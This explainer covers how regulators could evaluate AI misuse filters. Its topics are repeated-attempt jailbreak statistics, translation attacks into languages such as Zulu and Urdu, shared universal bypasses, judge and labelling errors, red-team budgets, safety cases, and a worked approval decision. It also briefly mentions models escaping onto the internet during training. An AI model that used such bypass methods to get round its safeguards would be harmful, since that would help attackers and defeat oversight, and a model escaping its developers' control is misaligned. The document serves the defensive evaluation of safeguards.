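Real attempts are not independent, because some requests are much more likely to get through than others. A test that tries each request once can't detect this. The three filters below all let through 1% of dangerous requests on the first attempt.

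| Chance of getting through on each try | Requests that succeed within 10 tries | Within 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for every request | 10% | 63% |
| 10% for one request in ten, zero for the rest | 7% | 10% |
| 100% for one request in 100, zero for the rest | 1% | 1% |

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimate how widely the chances vary by trying each request a limited number of times. If a share *S* of requests succeed within *n* tries, they predict that the share succeeding within a larger number, *N*, will be about

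1 − (1 − *S*)(*n*/*N*)^α.

The exponent α is small when many requests have almost no chance of succeeding on any one try, and the success rate then grows slowly with more tries. If α is 0.3 and 20% of requests succeed within 100 tries, about 60% should succeed within 1,000. Feng and colleagues used results from 100 tries to predict the success rate after 1,000. Their predictions were within two percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method. They also found that the attack that works better on the first try does not always stay ahead. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, one attack started behind another but had overtaken it by the 15th try.

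An attacker may succeed just by repeating a plain request. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2, an old and small open model. When they sent each request once, their strictest AI judge rated none of the answers harmful. After 100 tries at each, it had rated at least one answer harmful for half of the requests. Current models with separate filters should do much better, but one refusal is weak evidence that the next attempt will fail.

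Attackers also learn which wording to avoid, and a method that has worked once will probably work again. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that results over many tries differ depending on whether the attacks are near-copies of one another, varied, or adapted to each refusal. It recommends that testers fix the number of tries in advance, so they can't pick the number that gives the most convenient result.

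When people share a method for getting past a filter, their attempts tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model. If each has a separate 1% chance of getting past the filter, about ten will succeed. If there is instead a 1% chance that somebody publishes a method that works for all of them, the expected number is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that nobody succeeds and a 1% chance that everybody does. A long record without incidents would therefore be poor evidence that the filter was safe. Tricks for fooling age checks spread too, but many need something extra, such as an older brother willing to pose for the camera, whereas an attacker can copy and paste text that gets past a misuse filter.

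The company then has to repair the filter before anyone can do much harm. In a simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the risk takes three months to exceed the acceptable level after a universal jailbreak appears, because inexperienced attackers need a long time to finish their projects. A company that responds within a month is therefore fast enough. Clymer and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration, and they acknowledge that the approach may not work for harm that somebody can cause in a few days.

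### When experts disagree about what is dangerous

In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious a failure of Fable 5's filter had been. Amazon researchers had got the model to find several software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited a flaw. The government then ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users, and Anthropic withdrew the model from everyone because it couldn't immediately check users' nationality.

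Anthropic considered the bypass minor because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the same flaws and every model the company tested could write the same code. Two weeks after the withdrawal, the think tank CNAS (2026) wrote that the severity of the bypass was still contested. Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling it minor, but comparing the answers with those of other models is a sensible test of whether the bypass gave an attacker real help, though less conclusive than checking an age against a birth certificate.

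Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. The company says the few answers that still get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. A regulator should check that claim, because an attacker can keep repeating a technique that works less than 1% of the time.

People often disagree about less famous cases too. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators agreed with existing labels of harmful or safe on only 72.5% of prompts, and disagreed more often about prompts designed to get round a safeguard. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people read the same exchanges, and one marked 161 as harmful while the other marked 103. AI developers don't seem to agree either. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave different companies' models identical prompts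 about biology, and their refusal rates ranged from 0.6% to 94.9%.

Most researchers use software to judge whether an attack has succeeded, and the choice of judge can determine the result. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. A judge that only looked for phrases of refusal classed 96.0% of the attacks as successful, but an AI judge that assessed the answers classed 2.7% as successful. The researchers read 50 of one model's answers and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

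AI judges make mistakes as well. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared automated judges with human votes on 596 answers. A specialised classifier found 97% of the harmful answers, but about one in six of those it flagged was harmless. Three general chat models found between 6% and 65%. If a judge's precision is the share of its flags that are right, and its recall is the share of harmful answers it finds, then

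true success rate = reported rate × precision / recall.

An AI judge with 90% precision and 6% recall would report a true attack success rate of 10% as 0.7%. Correcting the reported rate for these errors only works if the judge is about as reliable on the new attacks as on the answers used to check it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used 6,442 human-checked answers and found that AI judges assessing attacks did only slightly better than chance on average.

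Labelling mistakes also limit how low an error rate anyone can measure. Suppose a share *e* of the requests in a "dangerous" test set are really harmless. A good filter lets nearly all of these through, and the test counts them as wrongful passes:

measured rate = (1 − *e*)*p* + *e*(1 − *q*).

If 5% of the labels are wrong, even a perfect filter appears to miss 5% of attacks. If the laboratory knows only that between 3% and 7% are wrong, a measured miss rate of 6.9% could mean that the filter misses no attacks or that it misses 4%, so the test can't show whether the filter meets a 1% limit.

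Mistakes matter even more when experts label ordinary traffic. Suppose ten million requests include 100 dangerous ones, and experts wrongly label one harmless request in 1,000 as dangerous. They will produce about 10,000 false labels alongside the 100 true ones. A perfect filter would appear to miss 99% of dangerous requests because it would allow the harmless ones that were mislabeled.

### Why an average rate can mislead

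One wrongful pass can do more harm than thousands of others. If *n*ᵢ is the number of dangerous requests of type *i*, *p*ᵢ is the share that the filter lets through and *h*ᵢ is the average harm from each, the expected harm is

Σ(*n*ᵢ × *p*ᵢ × *h*ᵢ).

Suppose a model receives 990 requests that would each do one unit of harm and ten that would each do 10,000.

| | Minor requests let through | Severe requests let through | Average wrongful-pass rate | Expected harm |
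|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 1% of 990 | 10% of 10 | 1.1% | 10,010 |
| Filter B | 10% of 990 | 1% of 10 | 9.9% | 1,099 |

Filter B lets through nine times as many dangerous requests as Filter A, but the expected harm is about a ninth as large. A regulator that set a single limit of 2% would approve Filter A and reject Filter B. Age checks rarely produce such extreme differences, because the harm to one child who gets in is unlikely to be 10,000 times the harm to another.

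*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) reports a possible real example involving an AI agent that used software tools. A defence reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 48% to 40%, but the number of attacks reaching the two most severe levels rose from one to three. These numbers are too small to show that the defence made severe attacks more common, but a regulator should still ask for results at each level of severity because the overall success rate could hide such an increase.

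Anthropic and its partners have drafted a five-level scale for bypasses in cybersecurity, running from "none" to "critical". Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If each step meant five times as much harm, one critical bypass would be as bad as 125 low ones. The score adds up how much ability the bypass gives an attacker, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find.

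The score depends on what other tools can already do, so a bypass that revealed Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw, would have been rated much more serious in December 2021, before other tools could find it, than today. That is reasonable, but a company could then lower a bypass's score by pointing to a competitor's weak safeguards. Adding the four scores is also questionable, because a bypass that gives experts a devastating new ability could lose points for being hard to find, even though one capable attacker might be enough to cause a disaster. Anthropic partly allows for this by letting assessors raise the final level but not lower it.

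Nobody knows the harm figures accurately. Severe requests account for nearly all of Filter A's total, so if the estimated harm from a severe request is ten times too high, that part of the total is too. The calculation is therefore more useful for comparing filters than for predicting how much harm one will allow.

### What red-team hours can prove

If testers find bypasses at a steady rate of *r* per hour, the chance that they find none in *T* hours is

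e^(−*rT*).

If testers find an average of one bypass per 1,000 hours, they will find none in 3,000 hours about 5% of the time. A clean result after 3,000 hours therefore suggests, with 95% confidence, a rate of at most about one bypass per 1,000 hours, much like the rule for a sample with no errors. At that rate, 20,000 people who each spent five hours attacking the released model could still find about 100 bypasses.

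The limit also applies only to attackers like the testers. If a bypass takes 100 hours of preparation, ten people working 300 hours each might find it, but 300 people working ten hours each will not, even though both groups work 3,000 hours in total. MLCommons (2026), an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, warns that familiar attacks can dominate a test, which underrepresents less visible kinds and makes a model look more resistant than it is.

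Cunningham and colleagues recorded the time participants said they had spent. They counted attempts only from people whose requests the filter refused more than 5% of the time, to leave out anyone using the access for other purposes. This rule is reasonable, but it could also exclude someone who had learned to avoid the filter almost completely.

A clean test result also covers only the kind of bypass that testers looked for. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), testers spent thousands of hours on the model's safeguards before launch and found no universal jailbreak, but within three days of launch the government had learned of the Amazon researchers' narrower method.

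Knowing how long it takes to get past a safeguard is more useful to a regulator that also knows how long attackers would keep trying. Clymer and colleagues combine this time with experts' estimates of how many people would attempt an attack, how long they would persist, how likely they would be to succeed and how much damage they would do. As a simplified example, suppose 100 people a year attempt an attack. Without AI, 1% would succeed, and with an unprotected model, 10% would. If the filter takes so long to beat that 80 of them give up on the model and attack without it, the expected number of successes is 80 × 0.01 + 20 × 0.1, or 2.8. The model therefore adds 1.8 successful attacks a year, compared with nine if it had no filter.

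Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy with highly uncertain inputs. It covers people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, so it doesn't show what a government's hackers could do. It also assumes that the AI model affects the risk only by changing how long an attack takes. Still, a regulator can dispute an estimate that 80 people would give up, but can't judge from a total of 3,000 hours alone whether the filter is good enough.

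Even a large red team is too small to test for very rare failures. The expected number of failures is the number of requests multiplied by the failure rate (*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, 2026). A rate of one in ten million would mean 100 failures per billion requests, but ordinary testing would need about 30 million tests without a failure to show that the rate was no higher. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers rates as low as one in a billion, where ordinary testing is not feasible.

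Researchers can instead measure how close a model comes to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues estimated the chance that each of several hundred requests would produce a particular dangerous answer, even if the model had not yet given it. They used the ten highest chances to work out how the maximum grows with the number of requests, then extended the trend. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

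Accuracy within a factor of ten is good for such a difficult problem, but if the forecast is ten failures, the actual number could still be anywhere from one to 100. The method also assumes that future requests will resemble those in the test, but attackers have good reason to try something different once a filter blocks them.

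## A procedure for judging a misuse filter or access gate

The nearest thing to an official procedure for judging misuse filters comes from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests AI models. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for AI companies. A company first states what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers it has in mind. It then lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, and plans when to reassess them. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough.

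The Institute wants outsiders to collect or check some of the evidence, and suggests publishing the company's argument with sensitive details removed. But the company still writes its own requirements and makes the final decision. A regulator could follow much the same order, but with limits the company did not choose.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary July 2025 code of practice. Under the code, safeguards must be robust enough to withstand attacks such as jailbreaks, and companies must evaluate whether they are. Each company defines how much risk is acceptable. To comply, OpenAI plans, among other steps, to reconsider its reports on each model at least every six months, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier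 Governance Framework for enterprises*.

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to TensorFeed. Those developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar. *AI #179 Part 2*, by the blogger thezvi, describes a proposed federal law, the FRONTIER Act, that would apply this approach nationally, with public safety frameworks, model reports and incident reports.

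None of the three laws sets a limit on the share of dangerous requests a filter may let through or of harmless requests it may block. Under SB 53, a company that promises to stop 99% of attacks and stops 97% may have broken the law, while a company that promises only "appropriate safeguards" probably has not. That gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague. The laws also focus on disasters. OpenAI's framework defines a systemic risk as one that could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage in a single incident, so thousands of small frauds that got past a filter might not count.

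### 1. Name the harm and the users covered

A misuse filter needs a starting point as definite as the legal age and type of content used for an age check. The Institute suggests turning a company's rule against using its model for cyberattacks into a requirement that its safeguards prevent such use. The requirement should also state whether the attackers are amateurs, criminal gangs or governments, because a filter that stops amateurs may not stop the others.

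*A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should test models against clear product safety specifications and realistic attackers before they turn to abstract ethical principles.

The regulator should ask for a document with examples of requests the filter must stop and requests it must allow. Outside experts then label a fresh batch of requests using only this document. If they often disagree, the document is too vague. For an access gate, it should also state who qualifies and what approval unlocks.

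### 2. Set limits for both errors

Before anyone sees the results, the regulator should set a maximum rate of wrongful passes at each level of severity, and a maximum rate of wrongful blocks both overall and in the worst-affected profession. Similarly, for an age check, it would fix the share of 17-year-olds who may pass before choosing a challenge age. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* argues that thresholds like these would make model release decisions more transparent. The regulator should be suspicious if a company gives only one of the two error rates, or proposes a limit just above its own result.

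These limits must tighten as models improve, so they should not be written into law. Parliament could decide how much extra harm is acceptable, and the regulator could set error limits to match. Those limits would expire after a year or when the company releases a more capable model, whichever comes first.

### 3. Test on hidden cases near the boundary

NIST keeps its test photographs secret, and the most informative ones for an age limit of 18 are of 17-year-olds. The equivalent for a filter is a secret set of requests, some just within the policy and some just outside it. For each dangerous request, experts could write a harmless one on the same subject. A question about how a nerve agent affects the body shares many words with a request for help making the agent. A filter that blocks both is detecting the subject without separating harmless requests from dangerous ones.

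Test material is harder to keep secret here than in NIST's tests. NIST runs a supplier's software on its own computers, but an AI company usually runs its filter on its own servers and can see every request a tester sends. Giving the filter to the regulator might not solve this, because a probe like Anthropic's works only with the model it monitors. The regulator should therefore write new requests for each test. If the filter does much better on the company's own examples than on the hidden ones, the company has probably trained it to pass a familiar test.

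Publishing the test could help attackers as well as companies. techUK (2024) reported that the Institute would publish selected results but keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. A regulator can publish the number of requests, how experts chose them and both error rates without releasing the requests or the attacks that worked.

The regulator would test a gate by sending false applications, much as mystery shoppers test age checks. If the company approves none of 150 applicants with invented credentials, the true rate of wrongful approvals is probably below 2%. Genuine researchers with unusual backgrounds should apply too, since a company could pass the first test by rejecting everyone.

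### 4. Test by language, dialect and profession

An age check that works badly for one ethnic group lets in more children from that group, but anyone can exploit a misuse filter that works badly in one language. An attacker who speaks only English can use software to translate the request and the answer. An average across languages could hide such a weakness, as an average across types of fake face can, so the limit on wrongful passes should apply to each language separately. Testers should also read the answers, because a model may give useless ones in a language it handles badly.

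Wrongful blocks affect some groups more than others. A filter trained mostly on standard English might mistake slang for a threat, and a filter might block a toxicologist's routine questions about poisons. For each profession the policy is likely to affect, the regulator should collect a few thousand harmless requests from people's real work, with confidential details removed. A high rate of wrongful blocks for any one profession is a sign of failure, even if the average rate is low.

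This testing is cheaper than comparing groups in an age check. A laboratory would have to recruit 15,000 teenagers to test an age check on 1,500 from each of ten groups, but it could test a misuse filter in ten languages by translating one set of 1,500 requests. Most of the cost would be in checking the translations and grading the answers.

### 5. Commission red-teaming with a fixed budget

Laboratories that test liveness detection decide in advance which fakes to present and how many times. Red-teamers can't list every attack beforehand, but the regulator can set the hours, the pay, the tools and the definition of a bypass before testing starts. Otherwise the company can stop testing when it likes the result. The regulator should also choose the testers and bill the company. A test of 3,000 hours at £100 an hour would cost £300,000, which a large AI company could easily afford.

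Clymer and colleagues recommend hiring contractors with proven skill at evading safeguards. The contractors would receive a flat wage, plus a bonus for demonstrating more risk, and would own no shares in the company. They can reword requests, make them in any order, use other AI models and buy bypasses that criminals sell. Real attackers have less freedom because they need answers in the order their project requires. The test will therefore probably overstate the danger.

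Testers who know the right answers can tell when the model is wrong, which gives them another advantage over attackers. The most realistic test would hide the answers from testers and penalise each wrong answer they submit. Clymer and colleagues choose a slightly stricter test, which hides the answers but lets testers submit up to once every five minutes without penalty.

The regulator should ask for a curve of dangerous answers obtained against hours of testing, as well as the total. Suppose a tester takes 40 hours to get one dangerous answer and then gets 49 more in two hours. The average of about 50 minutes per answer doesn't show that she has found a method that works on almost everything. A curve that suddenly steepens is a worse sign than several isolated bypasses.

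### 6. Inspect the live settings

Ofcom learned about missing challenge ages by requiring services to describe their settings, and a regulator needs the same power over AI companies. The regulator should ask them to state the filter's version and threshold, the products it covers, the customers who are exempt, and what happens when it stops working. A misuse filter should stop the model's output if the filter becomes unavailable, as OpenAI's system for controlling research models does, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

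Inspectors should also send the same test requests through the app, the developer API and every cloud company that resells the model. If one route lets through requests that the others block, the laboratory result doesn't apply to the whole service, and attackers will use that route.

### 7. Monitor traffic and appeals

The regulator should look for sudden changes in the number of blocks and check a sample of decisions, as it should with pass rates and appeals in age checks. An AI company should keep daily counts of blocks by subject, language and filter version. Outside experts should regularly judge a random sample of blocks afresh, including those that nobody appealed.

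Ordinary traffic contains too few dangerous requests to show how many get through, but the regulator can have its testers send some from ordinary-looking accounts. If the company's investigators later find 60 of 100 such accounts, they probably find between 50% and 70% of similar attackers. OpenAI already looks for misuse after the event using AI agents and people, who can combine evidence from several accounts, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The regulator's test would measure how well these searches work.

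Researchers outside the company will find some bypasses first. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* points out that these researchers often have no way to report a bypass, or must sign a broad confidentiality agreement before the company grades their report by unclear rules. It proposes an independent clearinghouse that would assess reports and warn every affected company. The clearinghouse would also give the regulator a count of bypasses that doesn't depend on what companies choose to disclose.

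### 8. Retest after changes

A certificate for one version of a face estimator is poor evidence about the next version, and companies change AI models and filters more often than they change face estimators. A new model, a retrained filter, a different threshold or a new tool such as web browsing should trigger a retest. Some events outside the company should also trigger one, such as the discovery of a new way to circumvent safeguards, which the AI Security Institute includes among the developments that could change what users can do with a model.

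Repeating every test after each change would overwhelm a regulator with few staff. After a small change, the company could rerun an automated test and a saved set of old attacks, and send the regulator the results. A new model would need a new hidden test and more red-teaming. Accredited laboratories could do most of this work, leaving the regulator to write the hidden requests, check a sample of the laboratories' grading and make the decision. OpenAI supports two California bills that could help create such laboratories: SB 813, on independent safety assessments, and AB 1405, on standards for AI auditors.

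The clearest sign of failure at this stage is an old attack that works again. The regulator should also worry if the company takes longer to fix bypasses than attackers take to exploit them.

### 9. Find an outcome measure the company doesn't control

Browsing records of American adults showed that total viewing fell little after Pornhub blocked whole states. Pornhub's own figures could not have shown this. For AI misuse, a regulator could ask police to record whether an offender used an AI model, and which one. Hospitals and insurers could report cyberattacks. The regulator could also track the price criminals pay for a working bypass. If it falls from £5,000 to £50, the filter has probably become easier to beat, although demand may also have fallen.

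For the rarest harms, even good records provide little reassurance, because three years without an attack are still consistent, at 95% confidence, with an average of one attack a year. Independent surveys of wrongly blocked professionals would produce useful results much sooner. If outside measures worsen while the company's figures improve, the regulator should suspect that the company is measuring the wrong thing.

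### Turning the evidence into a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers write them for aircraft and nuclear power stations. The example by Clymer and colleagues is an argument that an AI model will not add more than a stated amount of risk, and it depends on three main claims:

- The model could add that much risk only by helping inexperienced people in one particular way, such as developing one kind of weapon.
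- The risk will stay below the limit while the safeguards are in place, because tests overstate the danger and the company can respond within a month of a warning.
- The company will keep the safeguards in place.

Each claim rests on smaller ones. The second, for example, holds only if the test requests resemble real ones and the testers are more skilled than the attackers. This structure lets critics challenge a specific claim and shows how doubts add up. If a regulator is 90% sure of each of the three main claims, and the claims are independent, it should be only 73% sure that all three are true. The first claim seems particularly fragile because it depends on experts having thought of every serious way to misuse the model.

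To turn red-team hours into risk, Clymer and colleagues calculate how much the filter delays an attacker. Suppose an attacker with an unprotected model makes *Q* useful requests a day, and that getting *r* requests past the filter takes *E*(*r*) extra days. If *p*_pre is the chance of success with the unprotected model and *p*_post is the chance with the filter, then

*p*_post(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_pre(*r*/*Q*).

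The attacker makes the same progress as before, but later. The added risk per year is

*a* × *D* × ∫ (*p*_post(*t*) − *p*_none(*t*)) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

where *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the average damage from a successful one, *p*_none is the chance of success without the model, and *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers persist before giving up.

Suppose a model could help people make a poison gas, and experts expect 20 attempts a year. Testers need two extra days to get each day's worth of answers past the filter, so 30 days of progress takes 90 days. Each entry in the filtered column is therefore the unprotected result for a third of that time. Clymer and colleagues assume that nobody succeeds in under two weeks, so the first entry in that column is zero.

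| Attackers give up after | Attempts a year | Success without AI | Success with unprotected model | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 14 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 90 days | 5 | 0.4% | 6% | 1% |
| 270 days | 1 | 2% | 20% | 6% |

Without AI, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.04 a year. The unprotected model raises it to 0.64 and the filtered model to 0.11. The filter therefore reduces the model's contribution from 0.60 attacks a year to 0.07, or from about one every 20 months to one every 14 years.

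The filter helps here only because attackers run out of patience, so it would do much less against people willing to work for years. Clymer and colleagues also assume that attackers gain nothing from making extra requests in a day. But someone who finds a bypass and expects the company to fix it within a week might ask everything at once and save the answers. An inexperienced attacker may not know what to ask until an earlier step has failed, so this won't always work, but a regulator should test what happens if it does.

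OpenAI has begun to use safety cases too, mainly to address models that misbehave during training, for example by escaping onto the internet, rather than misuse. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It described full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledged that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation.

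In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* covered misuse as well. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves from research to use by staff, and again before public release. 日本時事新聞 reports that the company may stop training or withhold the model if the evidence falls short. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI has already held back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra. These delays suggest that the reviews have consequences, but OpenAI is still judging its own models and safeguards. An internal safety group may examine the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

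Outside evaluators could provide a stronger check. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that will evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A regulator with a legal right to inspect the filter could avoid depending on such promises.

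### A worked decision

Suppose the company with the poison-gas filter has tried its model with a small group of customers and now wants approval for a general release. The regulator sets a 2% limit on wrongful passes in each language. As in the age-check test for a 2% limit, it uses 1,500 cases and allows 20 errors. It also limits wrongful blocks to 0.1% of ordinary requests and 2% of chemists' requests. The model may add no more than 0.1 successful attacks a year.

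| Test | Limit | First version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests let through in English, out of 1,500 | 20 | 13 | 14 |
| Dangerous requests let through in Urdu, out of 1,500 | 20 | 96 | 15 |
| Ordinary harmless requests blocked, out of 100,000 | 100 | 62 | 71 |
| Chemists' harmless requests blocked, out of 2,000 | 40 | 130 | 134 |
| Successful attacks added per year | 0.1 | Not tested | 0.07 |
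| Longest time to repair a bypass | 30 days | 12 days | 9 days |

The regulator should reject the first version. It lets through 6.4% of dangerous requests in Urdu, and the good result in English doesn't make up for this, because attackers can translate their requests into Urdu. There is no point in paying for 3,000 hours of red-teaming until the company has fixed this obvious weakness.

The company then uses software to translate Urdu requests into English before they reach the filter. The regulator tests the corrected version on new requests, and it meets every limit except the one for chemists, because it blocks 6.7% of their harmless requests. Inspectors find the same filter and threshold on every route to the model.

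The regulator should accept this version with conditions, because the company can correct wrongful blocks after release but could not undo a poisoning. A wrongly blocked chemist loses time, but she can usually find the information elsewhere. The company would have 60 days to open an access gate for vetted chemists, and the gate would first have to reject all 150 false applications in a test. The company would also pay for 100 hours of independent red-teaming a month. Approval would end after a year, or sooner if the company released a more capable model or took more than 30 days to repair a bypass.

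The estimate of 20 attempts a year also needs regular review. If the other figures stayed the same, 29 attempts would push the added risk just over the limit, and the regulator would have to require a better filter or withdraw its approval.
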